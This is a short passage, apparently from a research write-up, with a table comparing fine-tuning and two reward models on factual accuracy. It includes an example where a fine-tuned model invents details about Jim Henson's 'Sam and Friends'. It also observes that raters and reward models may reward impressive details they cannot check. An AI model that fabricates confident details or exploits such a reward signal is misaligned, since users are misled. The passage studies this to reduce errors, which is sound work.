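| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, first reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, second reward model | 64% | 80% |

The last model made at least as many true claims as the one with ordinary fine-tuning, so the gain didn't come from leaving out true claims. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show by Jim Henson, the model with ordinary fine-tuning described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The last model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is still slightly wrong because it was a television programme. Human raters who compare two answers may make the same mistake as the first reward model if they reward impressive details they can't check.
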